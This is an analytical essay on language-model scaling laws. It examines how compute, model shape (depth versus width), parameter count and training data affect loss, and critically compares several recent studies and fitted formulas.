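Compute alone does not determine the loss, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same loss with less compute. Using published results, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that improved methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

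Gundlach and colleagues tried in 2025 to trace that figure to particular inventions. When they removed important innovations one at a time from small models, they could account for less than a factor of ten, and adding other innovations from the literature still left the total below 100. They reached 6,930 only by allowing some improvements to be worth more at larger scale. Most of that total came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, whose advantage grows with compute, so progress was far slower when measured on small models.

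Dividing compute better between N and D is another gain that depends on scale. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of its size. With the best split, a model could have matched Gopher's loss for about half of Gopher's compute. The 2020 rule would have done worse than Gopher at large budgets:

| Compute budget, in operations | Parameters under the 2020 rule | Extra compute needed compared with the best split |
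|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 7.8 billion | 1.4 times |
| 5.8 × 10²³ (Chinchilla's budget) | 800 billion | 6.5 times |

On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 6.5 is about a fifth of the way to 6,930, and Gopher's factor of two is less than a tenth. So reallocation was a valuable correction but a small part of the total, at least at these budgets. Laboratories can also make this gain only once. After finding the best split, they need better architectures, training methods or text to lower the frontier further.

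### Forecasts from compute alone

Compute is most useful for forecasting when the training recipe stays the same. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final loss by fitting a power law in compute, plus an irreducible loss, to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Gadre and colleagues also included the number of tokens per parameter, and predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens from experiments that used 300 times less compute.

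They then went from loss to test scores. The average error on 17 tasks followed

error = ε − k × e^(−cL),

with ε, k and c fitted to smaller models. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, this predicted the average error to within one percentage point, from experiments with a twentieth of the compute. Individual tasks were harder to predict, and the relation held among models trained on the same data.

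Forecasts over several years have to allow for changes in architecture and training methods. Forecasters commonly multiply physical compute by an efficiency factor and read the loss off the old curve at this "effective compute". This works if a new method moves the whole curve sideways. Gundlach and colleagues' tests of newer transformer features are consistent with such a shift, since the exponent hardly changed. The switch from LSTMs to transformers is not, and neither are mixtures of experts if their leverage keeps growing. Suppose small runs show a sevenfold saving in compute, and the saving grows as C^0.1. With a thousand times more compute, the saving would be fourteenfold, so a forecaster who kept the factor at seven would underestimate effective compute by a factor of two.

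How much such errors matter depends on what one is forecasting. At Chinchilla's budget, the refitted formula puts the frontier about 0.157 nats above the irreducible loss. A hundred times the compute would reduce this gap to 0.069 nats. If better methods also made that compute ten times as effective, the gap would be 0.046 nats, only 0.023 nats smaller.

Forecasting the compute needed to reach a given loss is much harder, because the curve is so flat. Near Chinchilla's compute budget, lowering the loss by 0.01 nats takes about 45% more compute. An error of only 0.01 nats in the predicted loss therefore means an error of almost half in the estimated training compute, even before accounting for new methods.

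## Whether shape matters when parameter count is fixed

On the parameter view, two networks with the same parameter count N have nearly the same loss unless one has an extreme shape. On the width-and-depth view, loss changes little near the best ratio of width to depth but rises further from it. The two views predict almost the same losses for ordinary shapes, so only tests on unusually shaped networks can distinguish them. They also differ on what happens as models grow, because if the best ratio changes with N, keeping the same ratio leaves the loss further and further above the best achievable at each size.

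Researchers began to question the 2020 result that same year. *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (Levine et al., 2020) argued from theory that adding layers is better than adding width only up to a threshold set by the width, and that the best depth for large models grows as the logarithm of width. *Scale Efficiently* (Tay et al., 2021) found that shape made little difference to pretraining loss but a large difference to performance on particular tasks after fine-tuning. Designers still often keep the ratio of width to depth fixed as they enlarge a model, although Bordelon and colleagues point out that existing theory could not show that this makes the best use of compute.

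### Deeper per operation, wider per hour

For *Gemstones* (2025), McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained 22 language models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each. Widths ranged from 256 to 3,072 and depths from 3 to 80 layers. At the larger sizes, the team trained one model of ordinary shape, one wide model and one deep one. At about a billion parameters, the ordinary model had 18 layers of width 1,792, the wide one had 8 layers of width 2,560, and the deep one had 36 layers of width 1,280.

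Deeper models consistently had lower losses. The team measured the loss on four collections of web text, and the models ranked the same on all four. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks also rose with depth among models that had used about the same compute.

McLeish and colleagues estimated how much compute each shape needed to reach a given loss. The worst shapes needed about 50% more compute than the best. Under the 2020 law for compute, 50% more compute lowers the loss by a factor of 1.5^0.05, or about 2%, which is compatible with the 2020 finding that loss varies by only a few percent across shapes.

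Wide models did best when the team counted GPU hours instead of operations. The worst shapes took more than three times as many GPU hours as the best one. Layers have to be computed in order, but several chips can share the large matrices of a wide layer. The team's software split layers across chips rather than assigning different layers to different chips, so the ranking might differ with other software.

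Two details of the experiment favoured the deep models. These models have separate input and output vocabulary tables, which together hold 258 million weights at width 2,560 but 129 million at width 1,280. If two models have the same total, the wide one has about 130 million fewer weights in its layers, which raises its loss by roughly 0.02 nats at this size. The widest models also had sudden spikes in loss during training, and for the most extreme ones the team had to return to earlier checkpoints and change the learning rate.

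The choice of model shapes also affects estimates of how to divide compute between model size and training data. When Gemstones fitted the Chinchilla form to all its models, the best model size for a compute budget C grew as C^0.70, compared with C^0.51 for the original Chinchilla data. When it used only five models from each set, chosen to have similar sizes, shapes and token counts, the exponents were 0.63 and 0.61. Most of the disagreement therefore came from which models each set contained.

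### A 64-layer model with a higher loss

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained 30 transformers with 27 million to about 7 billion parameters and argue that most large models are too deep. They say the error signal that training sends back through a network fades on its way from the last layer to the first, so the early layers of a very deep network receive too weak a signal to learn and their parameters are wasted. After 1,000 training steps, they measured an exponential fade over a distance that grew with width m as m^0.44.

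The paper's main evidence is a pair of models at the largest scale:

| | 32 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 4,096 | 2,816 |
| Parameters, with embeddings | 6.86 billion | 6.38 billion |
| Training compute, in operations | 5.89 × 10²¹ | 5.30 × 10²¹ |
| Loss | 2.298 | 2.417 |

The deeper model's loss is 0.12 nats higher, but it also has 7% fewer parameters and used 10% less compute. The shortfall in parameters and tokens accounts for only about 0.007 nats of that gap, according to the refitted Chinchilla formula.

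A second result is weaker. With width fixed at 512, the loss was 3.435 for 16 layers, 3.468 for 24 and 3.441 for 32. These three runs suggest that extra layers had stopped helping, since the 32-layer network was only 0.006 nats worse than the 16-layer one. Fahim and Karim take the 0.033-nat rise at 24 layers as proof that extra layers can hurt, but they trained each network once, and chance differences between runs in the 2020 experiments were between 0.02 and 0.05 nats.

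Whether existing models count as too deep depends on which of the paper's formulas one uses. The paper calls GPT-3, which has 96 layers, about four times too deep, because its rule of thumb for a model of width m, 2.43 ln m, gives a limit of only 23. But the paper also equates this critical depth with the distance over which the error signal fades, which it measures as 2.06 × m^0.44. For GPT-3's width of 12,288, this gives a limit of about 130 layers, which would make GPT-3 acceptable. The power law also fitted the measurements of fading far better than a logarithm did. The best of the paper's own 3-billion-parameter models has 40 layers, about twice the limit from the rule of thumb.

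### 152 small shapes

The most detailed sweep is the one by Sun and colleagues, with 12 parameter budgets from 0.3 to 50 million. Their models predict text one byte at a time, so their losses are in nats per byte. The best depth rose from 6 layers at 0.3 million parameters to 20 at 10 million and 40 at 50 million, though not smoothly. A curve fitted to all the shapes puts the best depth at

ℓ = 5.3 × (N/10⁶)^0.46,

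where N includes the small embedding tables.

In the larger models, the loss hardly changed near the best depth. With 30 million parameters, the best network had 32 layers of width 268. Networks with 12 to 64 layers came within 0.8% of its loss, although their ratios of width to depth ranged from 40 down to 3. The loss was 2.5% higher with six layers and 25% higher with one.

At the smallest parameter counts, shapes are harder to compare because the networks processed different amounts of text. Among the networks with 0.3 million parameters, those with four and six layers processed 74 million bytes and reached a loss of 1.95, while the five-layer network processed only 60 million bytes and reached 2.01. From 10 million parameters upwards, all shapes with the same parameter count processed nearly the same amount of text.

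The study mainly aimed to explain why some shapes work better. For each input, Sun and colleagues calculate how much each output score changes when each input number changes slightly. They collect these sensitivities in a matrix, average it over many inputs, and summarise its size as a single number, F. F is large when a network reacts strongly to small changes, and also when changes in different inputs affect the outputs in similar ways, an overlap they call gradient superposition. They hypothesise that a well-shaped network amplifies its errors less and so has a smaller F.

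Within each budget of 10 million parameters or more, F and loss rose and fell together, with correlations of at least 0.95. At 1 million and 1.6 million parameters, the correlation was slightly negative. For linear regression, the team showed why F and error move together. When a model fits noise, the same oversized coefficients increase both. They have not shown that this happens in language models or that it makes one shape better than another. Parameter count N alone also predicted the losses of the best shapes more accurately than F did, so F cannot replace it.

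### How fast should depth grow?

The studies imply very different plans for a larger model. Comparing them requires restating the rule in *The Depth Delusion* in terms of N. Under that rule, the best depth grows as C^0.12 and the best width as C^0.34. Since N is proportional to ℓm², N would grow as C^(0.12 + 2 × 0.34), or C^0.80, and depth as N^(0.12/0.80), or N^0.15.

| Rule | Depth grows as | Depth after a thousandfold increase in N | Width after the same increase |
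|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ratio of width to depth | N^0.33 | 10 times | 10 times |
| Sun and colleagues | N^0.46 | 24 times | 6.5 times |
| Fahim and Karim | N^0.15 | 2.8 times | 19 times |
| Depth proportional to the logarithm of width, starting at width 512 | ln m | 1.5 times | 26 times |

The implied exponent of 0.80 is a reason for doubt. At that exponent, a laboratory with 1,000 times more compute would make its model 250 times larger but use only 4 times more training text. Later work puts the exponent near 0.5, so even Kaplan's 0.73 was too high.

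The exponents of 0.12 for depth and 0.34 for width do not follow from the paper's derivation either. Fahim and Karim start from a loss with one term in N and one in the number of tokens, and choose depth and width to minimise it for a fixed budget. Depth and width affect this loss only through N, so setting the derivative to zero gives the same equation for both. The calculation therefore determines the best N but not the best shape. With the 2020 exponents that they use, N should grow as C^0.56. Their final formulas give an exponent of 0.28 for both depth and width. The exponents cannot be estimated from the experiments, because the 18 smaller models all trained on 6.4 billion tokens whatever their size. The losses in the paper are still useful evidence about shape, but its growth rule is not.

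The exponent of 0.46 has better support but covers only small models. Sun and colleagues do not claim that the trend continues for larger ones. If it did, a model with GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters should have about 150 layers, while Liu and Gore's constants give 31.

Their result does not rule out separate terms for width and depth. They also fitted a formula with separate terms, in which the depth term fell as ℓ^(−0.27) and the width term as m^(−0.49). If the terms fall as ℓ^(−a) and m^(−b), the best depth at a given N grows as N^(b/(2a+b)), which here is N^0.48. When a budget was left out of the fit, the shape this formula predicted for it had a loss on average 0.0016 nats above that of the best network, compared with 0.0060 for the fitted curve. The conflict with Liu and Gore is therefore about whether the two exponents are equal. The fit set the irreducible loss to zero, which underestimates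 both exponents, perhaps by different proportions.

### Testing the width and depth terms

If both exponents are 1, the size-dependent part of the loss is c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ, and the cost of a wrong shape follows directly. Suppose the ratio m/ℓ changes to x times its best value while N stays fixed. Width is then multiplied by x^(1/3) and depth by x^(−2/3), which leaves ℓm² unchanged. At the best ratio, the width term makes up two thirds of the size-dependent loss and the depth term one third. The size-dependent loss is therefore multiplied by

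(2/3)x^(−1/3) + (1/3)x^(2/3).

The formula can be tested against Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 comparison of GPT-2's shape, with a ratio of 33, and the six-layer network, with a ratio of 715. If the best ratio is 64, as Liu and Gore estimated from the Chinchilla runs, x is 0.52 for GPT-2's shape and 11.2 for the six-layer network. The formula then gives 1.04 and 1.96, so the six-layer network should have nearly twice the size-dependent loss. With Liu and Gore's constants, the predicted gap at equal N is 0.26 nats, or 11% of the total loss, but the reported gap was at most 0.07 nats, or 3%.

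The prediction is hard to correct by changing the constants. The size-dependent loss at the best shape would have to be only about 0.075 nats to give a gap of 0.07 nats. Shrinking the network to 100 million parameters would then raise the loss by about 0.11 nats, whereas the 2020 law for N gives a rise of 0.52. A best ratio of about 125 or more would also correct the prediction, but Liu and Gore estimated 37 for Pythia.

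A six-layer network lies outside the range of the width-and-depth law. If the 1/ℓ term comes from averaging among the similar middle layers, such a network has only four of them. The shallowest Chinchilla model had eight layers and a width of 512, which gives a width-to-depth ratio of 64. So the 2020 comparison doesn't refute the law for ordinary networks.

*The Depth Delusion* provides a test with more layers. The table compares the measured losses with those calculated from Liu and Gore's constants. Both are in nats above the network with the lowest measured loss at each size.

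| Size | Depth ℓ | Width m | Ratio m/ℓ | Measured gap | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12 | 2,560 | 213 | 0.026 | 0.060 |
| | 24 | 1,792 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| | 48 | 1,280 | 27 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| | 64 | 1,152 | 18 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| | 80 | 1,024 | 13 | 0.157 | 0.073 |
| 3 billion | 16 | 3,840 | 240 | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| | 24 | 3,072 | 128 | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| | 40 | 2,432 | 61 | 0 | 0 |
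| | 72 | 1,792 | 25 | 0.162 | 0.023 |
| 7 billion | 32 | 4,096 | 128 | 0 | 0 |
| | 64 | 2,816 | 44 | 0.119 | −0.004 |

(The table leaves out a 56-layer network whose stated width and parameter count disagree. Another table in the paper gives different widths for some of these losses, but those widths do not match the stated counts.)

The best ratios at 1 and 3 billion parameters, 75 and 61, are close to the predicted 64. For shallow networks, the law is about right at 24 layers but overstates the penalty at 16 and 12, much as it does at 6 in the 2020 comparison. A term in 1/ℓ seems to rise too steeply at low layer counts. For networks of 64 layers or more, the measured penalty is two to seven times the prediction, and at 7 billion parameters the prediction has the wrong sign. Either very deep transformers perform worse than the law predicts, or training went poorly for these models.

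### Why the studies disagree

Model size alone does not explain why the studies found different best width-to-depth ratios. The best ratio was about 8 in the 50-million-parameter models of Sun and colleagues. The Gemstones models with between half a billion and 2 billion parameters did best at the deepest shapes tried, with ratios from 17 to 36, and the best models in *The Depth Delusion* had ratios from 61 to 128. Together, these results suggest that larger models should be relatively wider, but within their own sweep, Sun and colleagues found that the best ratio fell as models grew.

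The 2-billion-parameter Gemstones models were trained on about 175 tokens per parameter, while the 7-billion-parameter models in *The Depth Delusion* were trained on about 20. If deep networks learn slowly at first, short runs would make them look worse than they are. But the deep Gemstones models already had the lowest loss for their compute well before the end of training.

Poor tuning of the deep networks is a more likely cause. Fahim and Karim used a peak learning rate of 0.0003 for every shape and report comparing learning rates only for 16-layer networks, where doubling the rate raised the loss by 0.10 nats and cutting it to a third raised it by 0.06. If 0.0003 was equally far from the best rate for the 64-layer model, that could account for most of the 0.12-nat gap.

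But the learning rate may not be the whole explanation. McLeish and colleagues set theirs in proportion to 1/(m√ℓ). Since m√ℓ equals √(N/12), every shape with the same N gets the same learning rate, which is about 0.0002 for both of the 7-billion-parameter models. They also started the later layers with smaller output weights, which helps keep deep networks stable. Fahim and Karim used no special method to stabilise theirs, and acknowledge that one might make deeper networks worthwhile. According to Sun and colleagues, work on a method called CompleteP has shown that adjusting the training set-up to depth can make deep models more efficient.

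Sun and colleagues used one base learning rate for all their small models and gave each attention head only four dimensions, compared with 128 in Gemstones. A 50-million-parameter network with one layer therefore had 500 heads. Such small heads may make extra layers unusually valuable, though nobody has tested this.

Unequal parameter counts matter least in the 7-billion-parameter comparison and more in Gemstones, where they favour the deep models. Regardless of these explanations, the results agree that the loss changes by 1% or less within a factor of two of the best depth, both in the 1-billion-parameter runs of *The Depth Delusion* and in Sun and colleagues' models with 10 million parameters or more. Their smallest models were more sensitive to depth. At 0.3 million parameters, going from the best depth of 6 layers to 12 raised the loss by 4%.

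### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment is a full grid, with a model trained at every combination of depth and width. In *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained such a grid for a different task, finding short routes through 100 cities. They combined four depths from 6 to 42 layers with three widths from 128 to 512, and measured how much longer the models' routes were than a standard solver's.

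Shape mattered a great deal here. A network with 42 layers and 9 million parameters beat one with 12 layers and 41 million. A single power law in N missed the measured gaps by 34% on average. With width fixed, the gap fell almost exactly in proportion to 1/ℓ, while adding parameters by increasing width helped much less. The result isn't direct evidence about test loss on text, but it shows that shape matters for transformers on at least one task.

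For language, the grid should hold the non-embedding parameter count N fixed and match the number of training tokens. The learning rate and initial weights need separate tuning for each shape, and each shape needs several random seeds because many of the differences are below 0.05 nats. At 1.5 billion parameters, networks with 16, 32, 64 and 150 layers would be enough to distinguish most of the predictions. Sun and colleagues' trend puts the best depth near 150 layers, while Liu and Gore's constants put it near 31 and predict a loss 0.15 nats higher at 150. If loss depends mainly on parameter count, all four networks' losses should be within a few percent of one another, unless 150 layers counts as extreme. If the 64-layer network still did much worse than the 32-layer one after careful tuning, Fahim and Karim would be right that depth itself does harm.

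Finding how the best depth grows with parameter count is harder. If parameters increase tenfold, depth should increase 2.2 times under a constant width-to-depth ratio and 2.9 times under the N^0.46 rule. But under Liu and Gore's law, making a network a third too deep raises its loss by only about 0.006 nats, less than the difference between two random seeds. Comparing only the best network at each size will therefore not work. Researchers would have to fit the whole curve of loss against depth, including networks that are much too shallow or too deep, at sizes spanning a factor of a hundred or more.

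## Whether the effects of model size and data can be told apart

An experiment can separate the effects of model size and data only if it varies them independently. In the standard 2020 runs, every model processed about 131 billion tokens, so the final losses follow the same power law whether plotted against parameters (N) or compute (C). Because the number of tokens (D) never changes, a data term would be a constant that no fit could distinguish from irreducible loss.

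Kaplan and colleagues could separate the effects of model size and data only with their learning curves and their runs on subsets of the text. Many later studies have trained every model on the same number of tokens per parameter, often 20. This is a sensible way to train a model, but it makes parameters, data and compute rise together, so their effects are hard to separate.

### Two explanations for the same losses

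Suppose a laboratory always uses 20 tokens per parameter, and two of its researchers fit different formulas to the results:

L = 800/N^0.35 + 571/D^0.35 + 1.8

L = 200/N^0.35 + 2,283/D^0.35 + 1.8

When D = 20N, D^0.35 is 2.85 times N^0.35, so both formulas become 1,000/N^0.35 + 1.8. Limited model size accounts for 80% of the reducible loss in the first formula, but limited data accounts for 80% in the second.

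| Parameters N | Tokens D | Loss if size accounts for 80% | Loss if data accounts for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 3.38 | 3.38 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 2.43 | 2.19 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 2.19 | 2.43 |

The runs in the last two rows would settle the disagreement. Both use the same compute, but one formula predicts a better result from the large model and the other predicts a better result from the long training run. More runs at 20 tokens per parameter, like those in the first three rows, would not settle it, however many were added.

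In practice, the exponents for model size and data are not exactly equal, but the difference helps very little in telling the two effects apart. With the refitted Chinchilla exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, the ratio of the size term to the data term changes by only 9% when N grows a hundredfold at a fixed number of tokens per parameter. A small error in the measured losses can easily hide this change.

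### How much variation is enough

Kricheli and colleagues proved how the problem depends on the gap between the exponents. They use a condition number that compares the uncertainty in the worst-determined combination of the coefficients A and B with that in the best-determined one. When all runs have the same number of tokens per parameter, the condition number grows as the inverse square of the gap. For the original Chinchilla exponents and the team's own model sizes, the confidence interval for A alone is about 10,000 times as wide as the interval for the combined coefficient. Their result also applies to the Kaplan form, but the problem is milder there because the relevant gap is larger.

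To test how this affects predictions, the team trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 to 77 million parameters, on five text collections. One set of runs used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other combined ten model sizes with 12 amounts of text in a grid. The team fitted four formulas to each set and used them to predict the losses of larger models and longer runs.

The fixed-ratio fits matched their own runs more closely but predicted the new ones worse, with an average error of 0.237 compared with 0.156 for the grid. The grid had the lower average error in 49 of 50 combinations of text, formula and training epoch. (The paper's main figure, a win rate of 97.3%, counts repeated fits to the same runs, so it is not based on 1,500 independent experiments.)

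Fitting to a single ratio can give much worse predictions than fitting to 12. In the most extreme case, the Kaplan form fitted to one ratio predicted new losses less accurately than guessing their average. But Kricheli and colleagues attribute these errors to the formula itself, not to the statistical problem in their theorem.

The choice of runs also changes the estimate of how the best model size grows with compute, C. On Wikipedia text, fitting the fixed-ratio runs gave C^0.36, while fitting the grid gave C^0.68. That difference is larger than the one between the 2020 and 2022 studies. Neither value is reliable, since the grid fit put the irreducible loss at zero.

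Kricheli and colleagues also devised a test that researchers can apply before training any models. Of 24 published sets of runs, 11 passed and 13 failed. The Chinchilla runs passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter. A set of 20 runs split between 20 and 400 tokens per parameter passes, but one split between 20 and 100 fails, although such borderline cases can pass under a more exact calculation.

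The benefit of a full grid is less clear for larger models. In ten public collections of runs, subsets that varied N and D freely did better only about half the time than subsets that kept to several fixed ratios of N to D. Even a full grid cannot separate compute from the product of N and D, because separating them requires sparse or looped models.

### Whether the effects add

A well-designed grid gives meaningful values for A and B only if the formula is right. In the Chinchilla form, the rate at which loss changes as parameters increase is

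∂L/∂N = −αA/N^(α+1).

This does not contain D, so differentiating it with respect to D gives zero:

∂²L/∂N∂D = 0.

The same is true of any formula that adds a function of N to a function of D. If this mixed derivative is not zero in real models, no choice of exponents can correct the formula.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, tested this with about 1,000 models trained at the Chinese company StepFun. They measured how much the loss fell when data grew by a factor of √2, and found that the improvement depended on model size. They proposed a formula called Farseer, in which both the coefficient and the exponent of the data term change with model size. On six test runs outside the fitted grid, including one with a 25.1-billion-parameter model, Farseer's average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula.

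Videau and colleagues, at Meta, estimated the mixed derivative directly from 404 of the Farseer runs, which trained models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters on 1 to 512 billion tokens. Around each point, they fitted a smooth surface to the losses of neighbouring runs and calculated the derivative from it. The derivative was non-zero across the grid and mostly negative. A negative value means that parameters and data each help more when there is more of the other.

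Their Skaling law, which raises the bracket (A/N^α + B/D^β) to the power k before adding E, can reproduce this. Its mixed derivative is proportional to k(k − 1), so it is zero when k = 1 and negative when k is between 0 and 1. The fitted k was 0.41 for the Farseer runs and 0.31 for 134 runs of Meta's own. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues mentioned a similar formula, without E, in a footnote but did not use it.

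A simpler fix would be to add a term to the Chinchilla form that multiplies a power of N by a power of D. This term would need a negative coefficient to make the mixed derivative negative. The formula could then predict that enlarging a model raises its loss when data is scarce, even if the model is well tuned, which the Skaling law never predicts.

Videau and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla and Skaling forms to part of each grid and predicted the remaining runs. The average errors, as percentages of the loss, were:

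| Runs to predict | Farseer, Chinchilla form | Farseer, Skaling law | Meta's runs, Chinchilla form | Meta's runs, Skaling law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the fitted range | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More data | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Far beyond both ranges | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

The Skaling law has one more constant than the Chinchilla form, so a closer fit to known runs would be unsurprising, but these predictions are for runs left out of the fit. The Farseer formula has nine constants and still did worse than the Skaling law in every row. The results for the most distant runs are less certain because they cover only seven Farseer runs and three Meta runs. On those seven, the Skaling law's gain over the Chinchilla form was negligible.

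Other groups have also found the interaction. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, and searched for a good learning rate and batch size for each combination. They also found k = 0.41. When they predicted the losses of the 1.7-billion-parameter model from smaller models, the error was 0.0056 nats with the Skaling law and 0.0174 with the Chinchilla form. They counted embedding parameters and the StepFun team did not, so the interaction is probably not caused by how parameters are counted.

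The effects of model size and data also interact when text is repeated. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports losses for five model sizes and four amounts of unique text, with the number of epochs, learning rate and weight decay tuned for each combination. The increase in loss from having 100 million unique tokens instead of 400 million grew with model size, whereas it would be the same for every model if loss were a plain sum of a model-size term and a data term.

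### Dividing the credit

If the effects interact, there is no single way to divide an improvement between model size and data. The constants from Ajroldi and colleagues give these losses, all within the range of their experiments:

| | 10 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens | Gain from more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | 2.840 | 2.688 | 0.152 |
| 1 billion parameters | 2.455 | 2.228 | 0.227 |
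| Gain from more parameters | 0.385 | 0.460 | |

Increasing model size and data tenfold each lowers the loss by 0.612 nats. If the laboratory enlarges the model first and then adds data, the larger model accounts for 0.385 of that, or 63%. If it adds data first, the larger model accounts for 0.460, or 75%. Both calculations are correct, and the losses give no reason to prefer either order. The order would make no difference if the loss were a plain sum of one term for model size and one for data.

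The same problem arises when dividing the remaining loss between model size and data. Suppose the size and data terms inside the bracket of the Skaling law are equal. With k = 1, unlimited parameters would remove half of the reducible loss and unlimited data would remove the other half. With k = 0.41, either one alone would remove only a quarter. That leaves half of the reducible loss, which would disappear only if both grew, so it can't be assigned to either.

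This limits what it can mean to say that parameters or data drive the loss. One can still say how much a particular model would gain from more parameters with its data held fixed. But a general claim that size accounts for some percentage of progress makes sense only if the effects of size and data simply add, or if one picks an arbitrary rule for dividing their joint effect.

### How strong is the interaction?

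In defence of the Chinchilla form, the interaction is fairly weak for small changes. On the Farseer runs, Videau and colleagues found that each added parameter lowers the loss about 35% more with ten times more data, but only about a twentieth as much in a model ten times larger. The benefit of an added parameter therefore depends mainly on model size. The benefit of an added token likewise depends mostly on how many tokens there already are, and rises by only about 17% when the model is ten times larger. The plain sum predicts losses within the fitted range with less than 1% error.

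That is a good defence of using the Chinchilla form to plan runs similar to ones already done, but a weaker defence of using it to divide the credit for progress over several orders of magnitude, because the interaction compounds. If the same trend held over a thousandfold increase in data, the 35% would become a factor of about 2.5.

For small changes, one can always compare the gain from 1% more parameters with the gain from 1% more data, even if the effects of model size and data interact. Which gain is larger depends on how a laboratory divided its compute budget between the two. At the compute-optimal split the gains are equal, as in the derivation of the Chinchilla rule. Parameters matter more only when the model is too small for its compute budget, and data matters more only when the model is too large.

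The strength of the interaction also varies between studies. When Videau and colleagues fitted their law to the original Chinchilla runs, k was 0.77, much closer to a plain sum, and the law was slightly less accurate than the Chinchilla form at predicting larger models. For models trained on code, k was between 0.77 and 0.90. The team suspects that part of the variation comes from training settings, because poor tuning can hide or distort an interaction. Nobody has trained the same grid of models with several tuning policies to measure how much of the variation tuning explains.

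The simplest estimate of the interaction uses four losses, one for each combination of two model sizes and two amounts of data. In the table above, the interaction is the difference between 0.227 and 0.152, or 0.075 nats. If each loss varies by about 0.02 nats between random seeds, as in 2020, the estimate has an error of about 0.04 nats, roughly half the interaction itself. Four runs would therefore be suggestive at best, which is why the evidence comes from grids of dozens or hundreds of runs.

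### Predictions far beyond the experiments

The studies agree less about what the interaction means for very large models. In the Skaling law, the exponent k applies to the whole bracket, so it does not affect the best split of compute for given values of the other constants. But fitting k changes those constants. On the Farseer runs, the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows, and estimates that assume no formula for the loss show the same trend. At 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the Skaling law gives an optimum of 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla form fitted to the same data gives about 380.

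But Li and colleagues concluded from their own formula that the best ratio rises with compute. The Skaling law also gives a rising ratio on Meta's runs. The evidence for an interaction between model size and data is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular change in how to divide compute between them.

The irreducible loss, E, is just as uncertain. On Meta's runs, letting k vary lowered the estimate of E from 1.75 to 1.14 nats. A small k makes the reducible part of the loss fall more slowly at large scale, so it can explain the same flattening as a larger E. Videau and colleagues write that none of their runs is large enough to tell the two explanations apart. Until there are larger runs, we don't know how much of the loss more parameters and data could remove.

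Even without k, the usual formula can fit the same runs with different constants that give very different predictions. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for constants in the Chinchilla formula that fit four published sets of runs at least as well as those found by the standard method. They then extended each fit to 300 times the largest training compute, at 20 tokens per parameter. The fits' predictions of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 for one set of runs and 146 for another. Part of this spread arose because the standard method had not found the best fit. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible score still differed by a factor of 75.

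Most published experiments also use models far smaller than those people want to predict. Of the 51 scaling papers that Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting*, only 13 involved training models with more than 2 billion parameters. Ajroldi and colleagues found that their small-scale laws held over roughly one more order of magnitude. Frontier training runs often exceed 10²⁵ operations, more than 2,000 times the largest run in the 404-run Farseer grid.
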